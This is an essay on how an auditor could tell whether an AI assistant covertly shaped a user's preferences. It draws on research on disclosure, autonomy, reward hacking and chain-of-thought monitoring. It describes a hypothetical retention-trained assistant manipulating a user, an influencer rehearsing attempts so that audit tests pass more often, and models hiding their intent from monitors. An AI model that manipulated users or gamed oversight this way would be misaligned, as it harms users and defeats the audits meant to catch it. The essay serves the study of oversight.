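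Sometimes a person does keep a preference for new reasons after learning how it was formed. Maya might read the transcripts, resent the assistant, and still conclude, for reasons she can now check, that she doesn't want a degree. But being able to offer new reasons doesn't show that they sustain the preference, as the choice-blindness experiments suggest. If the frames still sustain the audience's desire for ice cream, an observer would explain the desire by the frames, however well people described the flavour.

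The delay also changes what Maya has reason to want. If she has missed the application deadline and signed a lease in another town, not going to university may now be the sensible choice, even if she would never have chosen it had she known what the assistant was doing. Her preference would then survive disclosure because the influence had already changed her circumstances.

### Impressions that outlast their evidence

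Psychologists have studied after-the-fact disclosure for decades, because experimenters who deceive participants have to debrief them. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975), in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, gave participants false feedback that they had done well or badly at an unfamiliar task. They then told the participants that they had assigned this feedback at random. In two experiments with 60 high-school students and 144 undergraduates, participants' impressions of their own ability substantially persisted. In the second experiment, observers who had watched the feedback and overheard the debriefing also kept their impressions of the participants.

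Maya's loss of confidence with money is a fairly close parallel. She could accept the auditor's whole account and still feel incapable. However, when Ross and colleagues also explained to participants how impressions can outlast the evidence for them, participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves. An auditor should therefore explain this effect to Maya as well as telling her what the assistant did.

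In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980), participants read two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones. Some participants also wrote an explanation of the relationship. The beliefs tended to survive even after participants were told that the cases were fictitious, and the results suggest that people's own explanations help sustain such beliefs. An assistant could exploit this without lying, by regularly asking Maya why she feels so relieved to have dropped her plans. By December she would have accumulated reasons that don't depend on anything the auditor can discredit.

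A more forceful debriefing can have a larger effect, but it is also harder to interpret. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI model argued for a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. Participants then read that the AI might have used false information, and talked with a new model that had the transcript and the first model's instructions and tried to rebut each false claim. They ended up believing the theory less than they had before the experiment, so the debriefing must have done more than undo the first conversation. If the auditor debriefed Maya like this and she enrolled at university, nobody could tell whether she had recovered her own view or adopted the auditor's.

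Some people would also have changed their answers without any disclosure, as participants in the kidney study did. The procedure in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) helps with this problem. Participants who had selected a book chose between keeping it and taking a cash bonus, learned which products were sponsored, and then chose again. The analysis counts switches in both directions. If ordinary changes of mind go both ways about equally, but more people switch from the book to the cash than the reverse, that is evidence that disclosure made a difference. This evidence is about the group, so the reason any one person switched remains uncertain.

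### Influence that works when announced

Researchers can test the effect of advance disclosure on groups by randomly choosing whom to warn, though nobody can rerun Maya's year to test it on her. Some of this research concerns nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without restricting them. In 2015 George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a form stating what medical care someone would want if she became too ill to say. The researchers told some people about the form's default option before they completed it and others afterwards, and then let them revise their answers. The default still affected their answers.

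An influence that people rarely notice may still work when they are told about it. But a default option can keep working after disclosure because changing it takes effort or because people don't much care which option they get, so its continued effect doesn't show that it works through their judgement.

Evidence about AI persuasion is mixed. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models tried to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. When participants were told beforehand that the AI would try to persuade them, their belief still fell by 9.10 points, and the effect was not detectably weaker. The warning reduced it by an estimated 1.79 points, though the data are compatible with a reduction of up to about six. The AI was much less persuasive when it could not use evidence and reasoned counterargument. This fits the idea behind the covert-influence accounts, since an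 influencer who offers reasons that people can assess has less need to hide what it is doing.

In another experiment, however, disclosure halved the effect of a chatbot that also relied on facts and evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, randomly assigned 1,500 British adults to three groups and had each person discuss one of 60 policies with the same chatbot. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions. These included the position it would argue for and an order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points with no disclosure, 13.1 with the label alone, and 6.3 with the label and instructions.

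The average doesn't measure how much any one person's change of view depended on concealment, so it doesn't establish that about half of the chatbot's influence was covert. The participants who resisted may also have been discounting sound arguments. Even the group with no disclosure had heard that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so the order to conceal may have been what put people off. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together, and acknowledge that they can't separate the effects.

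A warning can also make people more suspicious of an AI system without reducing its influence on them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with an AI model instructed to take their side. Throughout the conversation, some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less and considered it slightly less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warning did not reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

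The estimates in that experiment don't rule out a small benefit from the warning. The warning was also vague, because it described what the chatbot *might* do and didn't reveal that someone had instructed it to take the user's side. Still, the result is a problem for an auditor who looks for signs that Maya took the disclosure seriously, because she might come to distrust the assistant and go on believing what it led her to believe about herself.

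### Labels on AI-generated messages

Regulators have mostly required a much simpler disclosure, that a system is AI or that its output is AI-generated. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies. Some participants read that an expert AI model had written it, some read that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved support by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but its effect on persuasion did not differ significantly from that of no label (a difference of 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).

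The label is unlikely to matter in a conversation with a chatbot, because people already know they are talking to an AI. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, at least 98% of participants in every group recognised that they had talked with an AI chatbot, including those who saw no label. Maya also knows that her assistant is an AI, but she doesn't know what its developer rewarded it for.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the images' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This response is reasonable because a photograph is evidence of an event only if the event helped to produce it. Arguments are different because a reader can assess one without knowing who wrote it, as long as she can check its premises.

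### Sound preferences with a bad-sounding origin

Whether Maya *should* revise her preference when she learns how it was formed depends on what she learns. If she learns that the assistant showed her the five considerations against university and left out the ten in favour, she should be much less confident. If she learns only that the developer makes money from her subscription, she has a reason to check the advice, but the advice may still be good.

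People don't always distinguish between these. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held but most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed the model to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Before the conversation, some participants read a message saying that the model's training data favoured sources on the other side of politics. The strongest version of the message also included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party.

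Participants who saw the strongest warning changed their views 28% less than those who saw none. Among people who had firmly held the mistaken belief, 22.1% abandoned it entirely after that warning, compared with 34.4% without one. A photograph of two people together is not evidence about whether tax cuts pay for themselves. If the economists are right, the warning kept some participants from correcting their mistake.

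Learning the source of a health message may also change people's preferences. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes earlier work by Karinshak and colleagues on pro-vaccination messages. People rated AI-written messages above those that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had used when the sources were hidden, but preferred the agency's messages when the sources were identified. However, a lower rating does not necessarily mean that a message was less persuasive.

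If Maya drops a preference because its origin repels her, the auditor should respect her decision. But that decision is about what she wants from now on, and the preference she gives up may have been her own.

Both kinds of error limit how much the auditor can learn. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of openly formed preferences survive disclosure, that 60% of covertly formed ones do, and that the auditor starts out thinking the two equally likely. If Maya's preference survives, the probability that it formed openly is

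$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6}=0.6$$

which is hardly better than a coin toss. If it fades, the probability that it formed covertly is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.1), or 80%. With these numbers, fading is more informative than surviving. But an influencer that learned to make covertly formed preferences last, so that 85% of them survived, would reduce the value of a pass to about 51%.

### Who writes the disclosure

An influencer that writes the disclosure doesn't even need to make the preference more durable. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave another group a milder text about bias in AI models, which named no political direction and added that AI companies try to correct the bias. People who read this text changed their views significantly more than those who read that the model favoured the other party, so a developer who could use either description would choose the mild one.

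Rauchfleisch and Jungherr recognise that whoever deploys a chatbot may describe its purpose misleadingly, and they argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. That would work best where someone has written the purpose down. Their participants could read the chatbot's instructions word for word, but nobody instructed Maya's assistant to talk her out of university. It learned to do so because its developer rewarded continued use. Even if the developer published the assistant's complete instructions, they might tell it only to be honest and helpful, and Maya would learn nothing about why it behaved as it did.

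Timing also leaves the test open to manipulation. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that disclosure changes people's responses when it tells them something new, and its effect may weaken with repetition. An assistant could cheerfully tell Maya, from the first week, that it enjoys their conversations and would hate to lose her to a lecture hall. When the auditor later told her that the developer had trained it to keep her, she might feel that she had always known.

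An independent author would remove the conflict of interest but would still have to find out how the preference arose, which the transcripts couldn't settle. If the auditor's account of Maya's year is wrong, her reaction shows only how she feels about events that didn't happen. The auditor could at least reduce the influence of wording by having the developer and one of its critics each write an accurate account, then showing each user one of the two at random. If far more people kept their preferences after reading the developer's account, the test would be measuring the writing at least as much as the preferences.

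## When a criterion can be both verifiable and robust

An influencer that can shape the person, the record and the wording of a disclosure seems able to get past any test an auditor might devise. Set out as an argument, the suspicion runs:

1. A test can use only what the overseer observes.
2. An influencer rewarded for passing looks for the cheapest way to produce passing observations.
3. Nobody optimises against what nobody observes.
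4. So only criteria that nobody can observe escape gaming.

Even if every premise of this argument is true, it doesn't follow that Maya's auditor must choose between criteria she can check and criteria worth checking. The easiest way to pass a test counts as gaming only if it leaves the criterion unmet. When an auditor checks complete transcripts against the schedule of tuition fees, the only way to pass is to get the fees right, so an influencer can optimise heavily for the test without making it less reliable.

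### What observations can settle

A short derivation shows when a test of this kind exists. Let *h* be a full history of Maya's year. It covers what the assistant wrote, what she thought, and how she would have reacted to things that never happened, since some criteria depend on that. Let *O*(*h*) be what the overseer sees of the history, and let *C*(*h*) equal 1 if the criterion holds and 0 if it doesn't. Let *F* be the set of histories that the influencer can bring about. A test *T* assigns a pass (1) or a fail (0) to each possible observation, and it makes no errors if *T*(*O*(*h*)) = *C*(*h*) for every history in *F*. Such a test exists exactly when, for any two histories *h* and *h*′ in *F*,

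$$O(h)=O(h') \;\Rightarrow\; C(h)=C(h')$$

An overseer can verify a criterion exactly when it never differs between two possible histories that look the same to her. Any test gives two such histories the same verdict, so if the criterion holds in only one of them, the verdict is wrong for one. Conversely, if the criterion has the same value in all histories that look the same, she can give each observation the verdict that is correct for every history that could have produced it.

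The case of Ann and Beth violates this condition for anyone who observes only the present. The tuition criterion satisfies it. So a verifiable criterion need not have a fragile test, and whether it does depends on *O* and *F*.

*F* is easy to overlook. A criterion can be verifiable across the histories that usually occur but not across those an optimiser would seek out. Asking someone whether she stands by her choice may separate the common histories fairly well, but a year with Maya's assistant adds histories that the question doesn't separate.

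An overseer can therefore observe more, so that she can tell apart histories that used to look alike, or limit what the influencer can do, so that some of the troublesome histories can't happen. For example, the developer might have to show every user who asks about university the same sheet listing all twenty considerations. The auditor would then have much less need to detect selective evidence. The assistant could still choose its tone and timing, though, and the limit helps only if somebody can confirm that the developer kept to it.

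Even when some histories that meet the criterion look the same as others that don't, the overseer can avoid false passes by passing an observation only if every history that could produce it meets the criterion. Suppose Maya wrote a dated letter to a friend, before she ever used the assistant, saying she wanted to give up the university plan because it was her parents' idea. The assistant can't have produced that letter, so the auditor can safely give it a lot of weight. But most people who change their minds by themselves leave no such letter, and an auditor who insisted on one would fail nearly all of them. The more an influencer can imitate, the fewer observations remain that only an authentic history could produce. If it can imitate all of them, the overseer can avoid false passes only by rejecting everybody.

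### What each theory would have to know

How much the auditor needs to see depends on which theory of autonomy she uses. In *Autonomy and the Problem of Socialisation*, Killmister suggests assessing theories partly by what extra information someone applying them would need to reach a verdict. She describes two young women, Julie and Meredith, whose much older partners each say they would find them more attractive with larger breasts. After thinking about it, Julie ends the relationship and Meredith decides to have implants. Killmister expects most readers to call Julie autonomous and to have at least some doubts about Meredith, and she deliberately leaves out details that might resolve those doubts.

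The same exercise works for Maya. Besides Christman and Mele, Killmister considers Natalie Stoljar, Andrea Westlund and a later view of Paul Benson's.

| Theory | What it asks about Maya's decision | What the auditor would have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Benson | Does she claim it as hers and stand behind it? | Her answer, and whether she means it |
| Westlund | Is she ready to defend it with reasons of her own? | How she responds when someone challenges those reasons |
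| Stoljar | Do false or oppressive norms motivate it? | Which norms really moved her, and whether they deserve criticism |
| Christman | Would she feel alienated from it if she knew its history? | The outcome of a reflection that may never happen, and what might distort it |
| Mele | Did it bypass her capacities, and could she shed it? | How her values arose, in some cases as far back as childhood |

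Many of Killmister's objections describe false passes or false fails. She cites a case from Albert Moll, an early writer on hypnosis, against Benson and Westlund. Moll told a hypnotised man to wrap a flower-pot in a cloth, put it on a sofa and bow to it three times. The man did so after waking. He explained that the plant had looked cold and that he had bowed because he was pleased with his idea. He endorsed what he did and had reasons for it. Killmister allows that the story may not be fully reliable, but it fits the choice-blindness experiments.

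Westlund's theory also classes some autonomous convictions as not autonomous. A woman whose reason is that all life is precious may have nothing further to say when someone asks her why, and the theory then seems to imply that one of her deepest convictions is not autonomous.

Mele's theory needs the most information of the five, but Killmister argues that it can still give the wrong result. Suppose Julie's parents taught her, before she could assess the idea, that a woman's worth doesn't depend on her looks. They also taught her to respect evidence, and she can't give up either attitude. When she later examines what they taught her about women and finds it reasonable, she relies on standards that she acquired in the same way. Mele would have to say that her decision to leave was not autonomous, although all she did was think critically. If Killmister is right, an auditor could reconstruct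 Julie's whole childhood and still wrongly conclude that she was not autonomous, because more information makes a test of the criterion more accurate but can't correct the criterion itself.

Benson tries to avoid cases like the flower-pot by adding conditions that exclude mind control and a serious lack of information. Killmister objects that these conditions then mostly determine whether an action is autonomous, and that claiming authority over the action starts to look peripheral. An auditor might welcome that change, because there can be evidence beyond Maya's own testimony of what someone told her and what she still doesn't know.

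Killmister herself proposes treating autonomy as a matter of degree instead of a yes-or-no question, by asking how far a person comprehended an action, reflected on it and resolved to do it. This makes the formal condition less demanding. If autonomy is scored from 0 to 1 and two look-alike histories should score 0.4 and 0.6, an auditor who reports 0.5 is off by only 0.1 in either case. Look-alike histories cause large errors only when their correct scores are far apart, as they are for Ann and Beth.

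### The cheapest way to pass

Most tests an auditor can use are merely right more often than not. Call a preference authentic if it meets the criterion and implanted if it doesn't. Suppose, for illustration, that authentic preferences pass 80% of the time and implanted ones 30%, and that the auditor starts out thinking the two equally likely. After a pass, the probability that the preference is authentic is

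$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.3}\approx 0.73$$

Now suppose the influencer can preview ten independent attempts at implanting the preference, perhaps on a simulation of Maya, and then use one that passes. All ten fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so an implanted preference now passes 97% of the time. The auditor's confidence after a pass falls to

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.97}\approx 0.45$$

The test's questions are the same as before, but a pass is now slight evidence against authenticity, because people who made up their own minds took the test once while the influencer rehearsed. Five previews are enough to push the probability that a pass comes from an authentic preference below one half. A fail is now about 88% likely to come from an authentic preference. Reversing the verdicts would help the auditor only briefly, since the influencer would then rehearse failing.

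The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If 30% of people would pass whatever the influencer did and the rest never would, ten previews would help the influencer no more than one. Real attempts presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. The auditor can also hold back a second test that the influencer cannot preview, with the same pass rates as the first and errors unrelated to the first test's. If Maya passes that too, the probability that her preference is authentic rises back to 69%.

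Rehearsal makes faking easy, but an influencer has no reason to fake if satisfying the criterion is even easier. Computer scientists study this choice as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt et al., 2015) describes it as a game in which one party designs a rule for sorting people, and those people respond strategically, using some of their own resources to do so. Institutions such as credit scorers often keep their rules secret for fear of gaming, but Hardt and colleagues looked for rules that would stay nearly optimal under public scrutiny. In experiments on real data, their approach classified people more accurately than standard methods when there was even a little gaming.

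Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separated gaming from improvement. Someone improves if she changes a feature that causes the outcome the institution cares about, and she games the rule if she changes a feature that is only correlated with that outcome. A borrower who pays off a debt may become more likely to repay the next loan, while one who finds a more flattering way to describe her job does not. A rule that treats both as cheating will be too conservative and harm people who improved. An auditor who rejected every preference that someone else had influenced would make this mistake with the man whose coach taught him to enjoy exercise.

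This suggests choosing tests in which the easiest way to pass is a real gain in autonomy. If an auditor asks Maya whether she *feels* capable of handling money, the assistant could pass by flattering her. Asking her to run her own finances for a month would instead give the assistant a reason to teach her, or at least to leave some decisions to her. Either would restore part of what she lost in the bad version of her year. But the assistant could teach her about money and still try to influence her view of university, so passing would be good evidence about her competence but poor evidence about that preference.

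Identifying which features are causes is a separate problem. Miller, Milli and Hardt argue that anyone who succeeds in encouraging improvement must have done some causal modelling, even if they don't call it that. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), later researchers have done this by making assumptions about the causal structure. Some learn from how people respond as the rule changes over time, while others use the published rules as instruments, sources of variation that help separate causes from correlations. Those two approaches apply only to regression, where the aim is to predict a number. *Causal Strategic Classification* extends the causal treatment to classification but focuses on accuracy.

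None of this transfers easily to autonomy. A lender eventually learns who repaid and can check a guess about causes against the result, but the auditor never learns whether Maya's preference was her own. A loan applicant also bears the burden of gaming her credit score herself, so a designer can deter her by making gaming more burdensome. Maya's assistant, however, can pass a test by taking up Maya's time or straining her friendships, and these burdens on her deter the assistant only if they also reduce its reward.

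Miller, Milli and Hardt add that the line between gaming and improvement often reflects a moral judgement. In lending, people can at least agree that repayment is the outcome that matters, but theories of autonomy disagree about whether an assistant that teaches Maya to prize an untroubled life has improved her or gamed her.

### Scores that are safe to optimise

Developers usually train on a score instead of a verdict, so they need to know when a system can safely maximise one quantity on behalf of people who care about another. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a precise condition. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation, and *J*₁ and *J*₂ are the expected totals that a policy earns under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two available policies π and π′ such that

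$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable, and raising the score (the proxy) can never lower the true reward.

In their example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the score counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the score counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter.

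Even the two-room score fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The first scores 1 and the second 0.5, even though the second gives the owner more clean rooms on average (1.5 rather than 1).

Skalse and colleagues proved that when all policies are available, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. If two reward functions meet neither condition, their sums increase in different directions, so wherever the policy can be adjusted freely, some small adjustment raises one and lowers the other. Excluding low-scoring policies doesn't prevent this,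 because the policies within any fixed margin of the best score still leave enough room for such an adjustment.

Maya's auditor might care equally whether Maya was fully informed, whether she could manage without the assistant, and whether she was free from pressure. A score based on only the first two would be safe if each condition either held or didn't. If the conditions hold to varying degrees, the assistant can raise the score by informing her a little better while putting her under far more pressure.

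Restricting the policies to a finite set changes the result. Skalse and colleagues proved that any such set has some unhackable score that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of the theorem by adding the requirement that the policies differ in more than one dimension. It also extends the impossibility result to imperfect models of the world but finds no matching guarantee for finite sets in that setting, which is discouraging for an auditor who hopes to replace Maya with a simulation. The original guarantee also doesn't identify which score is unhackable, so the auditor's particular test might still be hackable even if a developer restricted the assistant to a few fixed ways of responding to doubts about university.

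Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. A reward for washing dishes counts as hackable partly because a robot that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would score badly, though no one expects a dishwashing robot to find that policy. Their theorem also covers only finite models with rewards that add up step by step, and a judgement about a whole year of conversation may not have that form. So a hackable score could mislead, but training won't necessarily find a policy that exploits it.

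*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to what an overseer needs. It considers a score that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, such as typical human driving for an automated car. Reward hacking occurs when a system optimised for that score gets less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict and proves a result that rules out hacking in this sense for the reward functions it repairs.

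In Maya's case, the base policy could be an assistant that nobody trained to pass the auditor's test. The test may track autonomy well among that assistant's users. The auditor would then ask whether users of the optimised assistant end up less autonomous than users of the base assistant. This question is more modest than whether the score can ever mislead, but to answer it the auditor still needs a better measure of autonomy than the score, at least for a sample of users.

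### Signals kept out of training

Even if nobody optimises against what nobody observes, the overseer doesn't have to stay ignorant of a signal to keep it from being manipulated. She can observe it without letting it affect the influencer's reward.

AI developers already try to keep chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write out before they answer, both verifiable and robust. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that models often stated in this reasoning that they intended to cheat on a task, and that another model could flag such statements. When the researchers penalised the "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent. OpenAI therefore advised against applying strong optimisation pressure to the reasoning, so that it would remain useful for monitoring.

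In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of early guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express, in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, reports that under one guideline, the automated graders whose scores help to set the reward should not have access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to evade monitoring. The monitor and the grader may judge the same behaviour, but only the monitor reads the reasoning.

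An auditor could treat her interviews with users like Maya in the same way. The developer would train the assistant using rewards that didn't depend on what Maya told the auditor. Maya's answers would still reflect a year of the assistant's influence, but the assistant would have had no direct incentive to prepare her for the auditor's questions.

Keeping a signal out of training is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected three Anthropic models and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI found that it had made a similar mistake, but it detected no clear effect of the reasoning on the graders' scores. The models' monitorability scores, which measure how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour,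 also stayed fairly constant.

In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusion but described an effect that the evidence could have missed. The affected grader had judged 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training episodes. Suppose the model mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of those episodes, and the grader marked it down only then. The average effect on scores would be far too small to notice, yet the training run might be large enough to teach the model not to mention the goal. Redwood put the chance that the models had learned to hide anything so worrying at perhaps 3%.

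The review also describes two ways the signal can deteriorate even when no grader sees it. A developer may train a new model on the outputs of an older one whose reasoning was already misleading. Rewarding good answers can also change the reasoning that leads up to them. Maya's assistant could affect her interview with the auditor in a similar way. If people keep using an assistant when they can explain to their friends why they rely on it, training the assistant for continued use will produce users with good explanations, which they will also give to the auditor.

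Selecting between models can also optimize for a held-out signal. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and that a model needs a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. This is sensible, because a warning is of little use if nobody acts on it. But a developer whose model fails such a review could change a few settings, train another version and submit that, repeating this until one passes. The released model would then be the one that did best on the held-out signal, even though no grader had access to that signal.

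The arithmetic is the same as for the influencer's ten rehearsals if the versions pass or fail independently. But versions built from the same data will tend to pass or fail together, and training ten large models is expensive.

Selection exerts much less pressure than training. Choosing one version out of ten conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, while training adjusts a model over an enormous number of graded episodes. Selection therefore provides too little information to give an assistant an elaborate way to deceive auditors, but it can still pick out an assistant that already has one.

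Developers can limit the damage by finding out why a version failed review instead of just trying again. They can also reserve one set of checks for the final candidate and tell the auditor how many versions came before it. If she knows that there were ten, she can use 45% instead of 73%. This selection can also happen without anyone intending it. If a regulator withdraws every assistant that fails an audit, the ones left on the market after several years will include those that happened to be good at passing.

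### Standards that nobody enforces

A signal that never affected any decision would be safe from all these pressures, but useless. Unobservable criteria have a similar problem. They may escape gaming, but nobody can enforce a criterion without being able to observe whether it holds. Christman's condition may be as good an account of what Maya is owed as it was in 2009, since no one has trained an assistant to imitate it, but no assistant has to satisfy it either.

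Harm can also occur when nobody is gaming the criterion. An influencer pursuing another goal can alter facts that nobody measures, as when training for continued use entrenches an attachment. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell about scores that leave out some of the features people value. Under suitable assumptions, including that each further gain is harder to achieve and worth less, optimising such a score can drive the true reward arbitrarily low, because the system sacrifices the omitted features for small gains in the included ones. If reflection makes Maya a little less likely to open the app, an assistant trained for continued use will tend to crowd out reflection, even though nobody rewarded it for doing so.

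An unobserved criterion keeps its meaning but may well go unmet. It can still be useful if the overseer doesn't try to apply it to everyone. She could use a quick test for most people and investigate a small random sample in depth to see how often the test agrees with the criterion. With the pass rates above, about 14 out of 50 people who passed would have implanted preferences if the influencer had not rehearsed, and about 27 if it had previewed ten attempts. A difference that large would be hard to miss, and it would give the overseer reason to replace the test before many more people passed it, although she still wouldn't know which people outside the sample had passed wrongly.

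This depends on the deeper investigation being much more accurate than the quick test. Fifty more interviews would not be enough, because the influencer may have prepared those people too. The auditor would need evidence the influencer could not have shaped, such as the letter Maya wrote before the assistant arrived.

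## Examining the influencer instead of the person

Few users have anything like Maya's old letter to show an auditor, but the auditor can always examine the assistant. Its developer stores the conversations, knows what the training rewarded, and can run the same model again. None of this depends on Maya's state of mind. So the auditor could ask whether the assistant manipulated Maya instead of whether her preference is her own.

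### What the manipulator intends

Some philosophers define manipulation by facts about the influencer alone. *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) examines the most influential definition of this kind, from Robert Noggle in 1996. Noggle pictures a person's beliefs, desires and emotions as levers with ideal settings. Beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should fit what she thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw her attention to what matters most. Someone manipulates her if he intentionally moves these levers away from the settings *he* considers ideal for her.

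Noggle chose the influencer's ideals as the standard because he doubted that objective standards exist for every emotion, and because an influencer often can't know the other person's ideals. This also makes manipulation resemble lying, since a liar asserts what he himself believes to be false. Suppose a human adviser thinks Maya should weigh the cost of a degree against what she would learn, but talks only about the cost to keep her as a client. He manipulates her even if all his figures are correct, so the definition covers the selective use of true evidence, which a check for bypassing can miss.

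Werner mainly objects that the definition excuses people whose ideals are bad enough. He imagines Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal condition when they serve his interests. Egon lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but he never leads anyone away from what he considers ideal for them, so under this definition he never manipulates anyone. If he felt sympathy for someone and treated them honestly, against his own convictions, that would count as manipulation.

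An AI assistant could be excused in the same way. Training it to keep people using it might leave it with no view about what is ideal for Maya, and so no standard to violate. Or the training might lead it to represent the ideal user as one who returns every day, in which case encouraging Maya to return would not violate its standard.

Noggle acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to detect manipulation as he defines it, and recommended that people examine their own intentions. In 2018 he suggested using objective standards for questions of public policy, such as whether health professionals should use nudges. This suggestion suits an audit, which is more like a policy question than an accusation against a friend. But the auditor must then decide what Maya ought to have believed and felt. The auditor can look up the tuition fees, but has no similar reference for how relieved a person should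 feel about giving up a plan.

### Carelessness about reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that manipulators usually don't aim to make anyone's attitudes worse. They want a result and don't care how they get it. For instance, a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad where pupils will take it wants them to eat salad and doesn't want them to choose badly. Klenk therefore defines manipulation as a kind of negligence. An influencer avoids manipulating someone only if his method reveals reasons to her and he would have chosen another method if it hadn't. A method reveals reasons when it makes her more likely to act on her reasons *because* she recognises them, and it can do this through her feelings as well as through argument.

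This definition fits an assistant that nobody designed to be malicious, and an auditor can test for it. Klenk suggests that causal models could help to assess whether an influencer would have acted differently. The auditor can mostly only guess at this with a human influencer, but she can run an assistant again with a different input. Suppose the assistant told Maya in March that she couldn't afford the degree. The auditor could change Maya's message to mention a full scholarship. If the assistant drops the objection and has no other, the objection depended on the reason it gave. If it now objects that the commute is too long, and then, when the auditor shortens the commute, that the course is too theoretical, it was discouraging Maya before it had a reason to.

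The verdict also depends on whose choice the auditor examines. In the benign version of Maya's year, the assistant's replies might follow her reasons closely. But the developer chose to reward the assistant for continued use because that retains customers, and would presumably have kept the reward even if it had made the replies less informative. Under Klenk's definition, the developer may then have been negligent while the assistant was not. This result isn't absurd, since Klenk doesn't consider all manipulation wrong, but a test that every product with a commercial objective fails would not help distinguish Maya's two histories.

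Even a correct verdict on the assistant would not settle whether Maya was manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk distinguishes manipulative behaviour from manipulated behaviour, and admits that his account of the manipulator reveals almost nothing about the person being targeted. He proposes that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's belief that Desdemona is unfaithful is manipulated because Iago's scheming explains it, and it would still be manipulated if she really had been unfaithful. But if Iago had been honest and Othello had got the same idea from a bad dream, the belief would be tragic but not manipulated. Maya might likewise have ignored her assistant's attempts to talk her out of university and changed her mind because of something her sister said.

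### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation by an AI system into four properties. It doesn't settle on a definition, because each property causes problems when included and often when left out.

| Property | What the auditor would ask | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the user increase the system's reward in training? | A system may not act on an incentive, or may copy manipulation from human text without having one |
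| Intent | Does the system reason or plan about how its behaviour serves an objective? | Researchers disagree about what counts as planning in a machine |
| Covertness | Is the user unaware of how the system is trying to change her? | It is unclear what she must know, and asking her may prompt a yes |
| Harm | Is she worse off than she would have been otherwise? | Someone has to choose the comparison and judge which changes are bad |

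Incentives are the easiest of these to examine without Maya. The auditor draws a diagram of what affects what during training and looks for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through the user's state of mind. In this case, the path runs from the assistant's replies to Maya's plans, then to the time she spends with the assistant, and then to the reward. But a system that chooses the order of pupils' mathematics exercises also has an incentive to change their beliefs, and needs that incentive to be useful.

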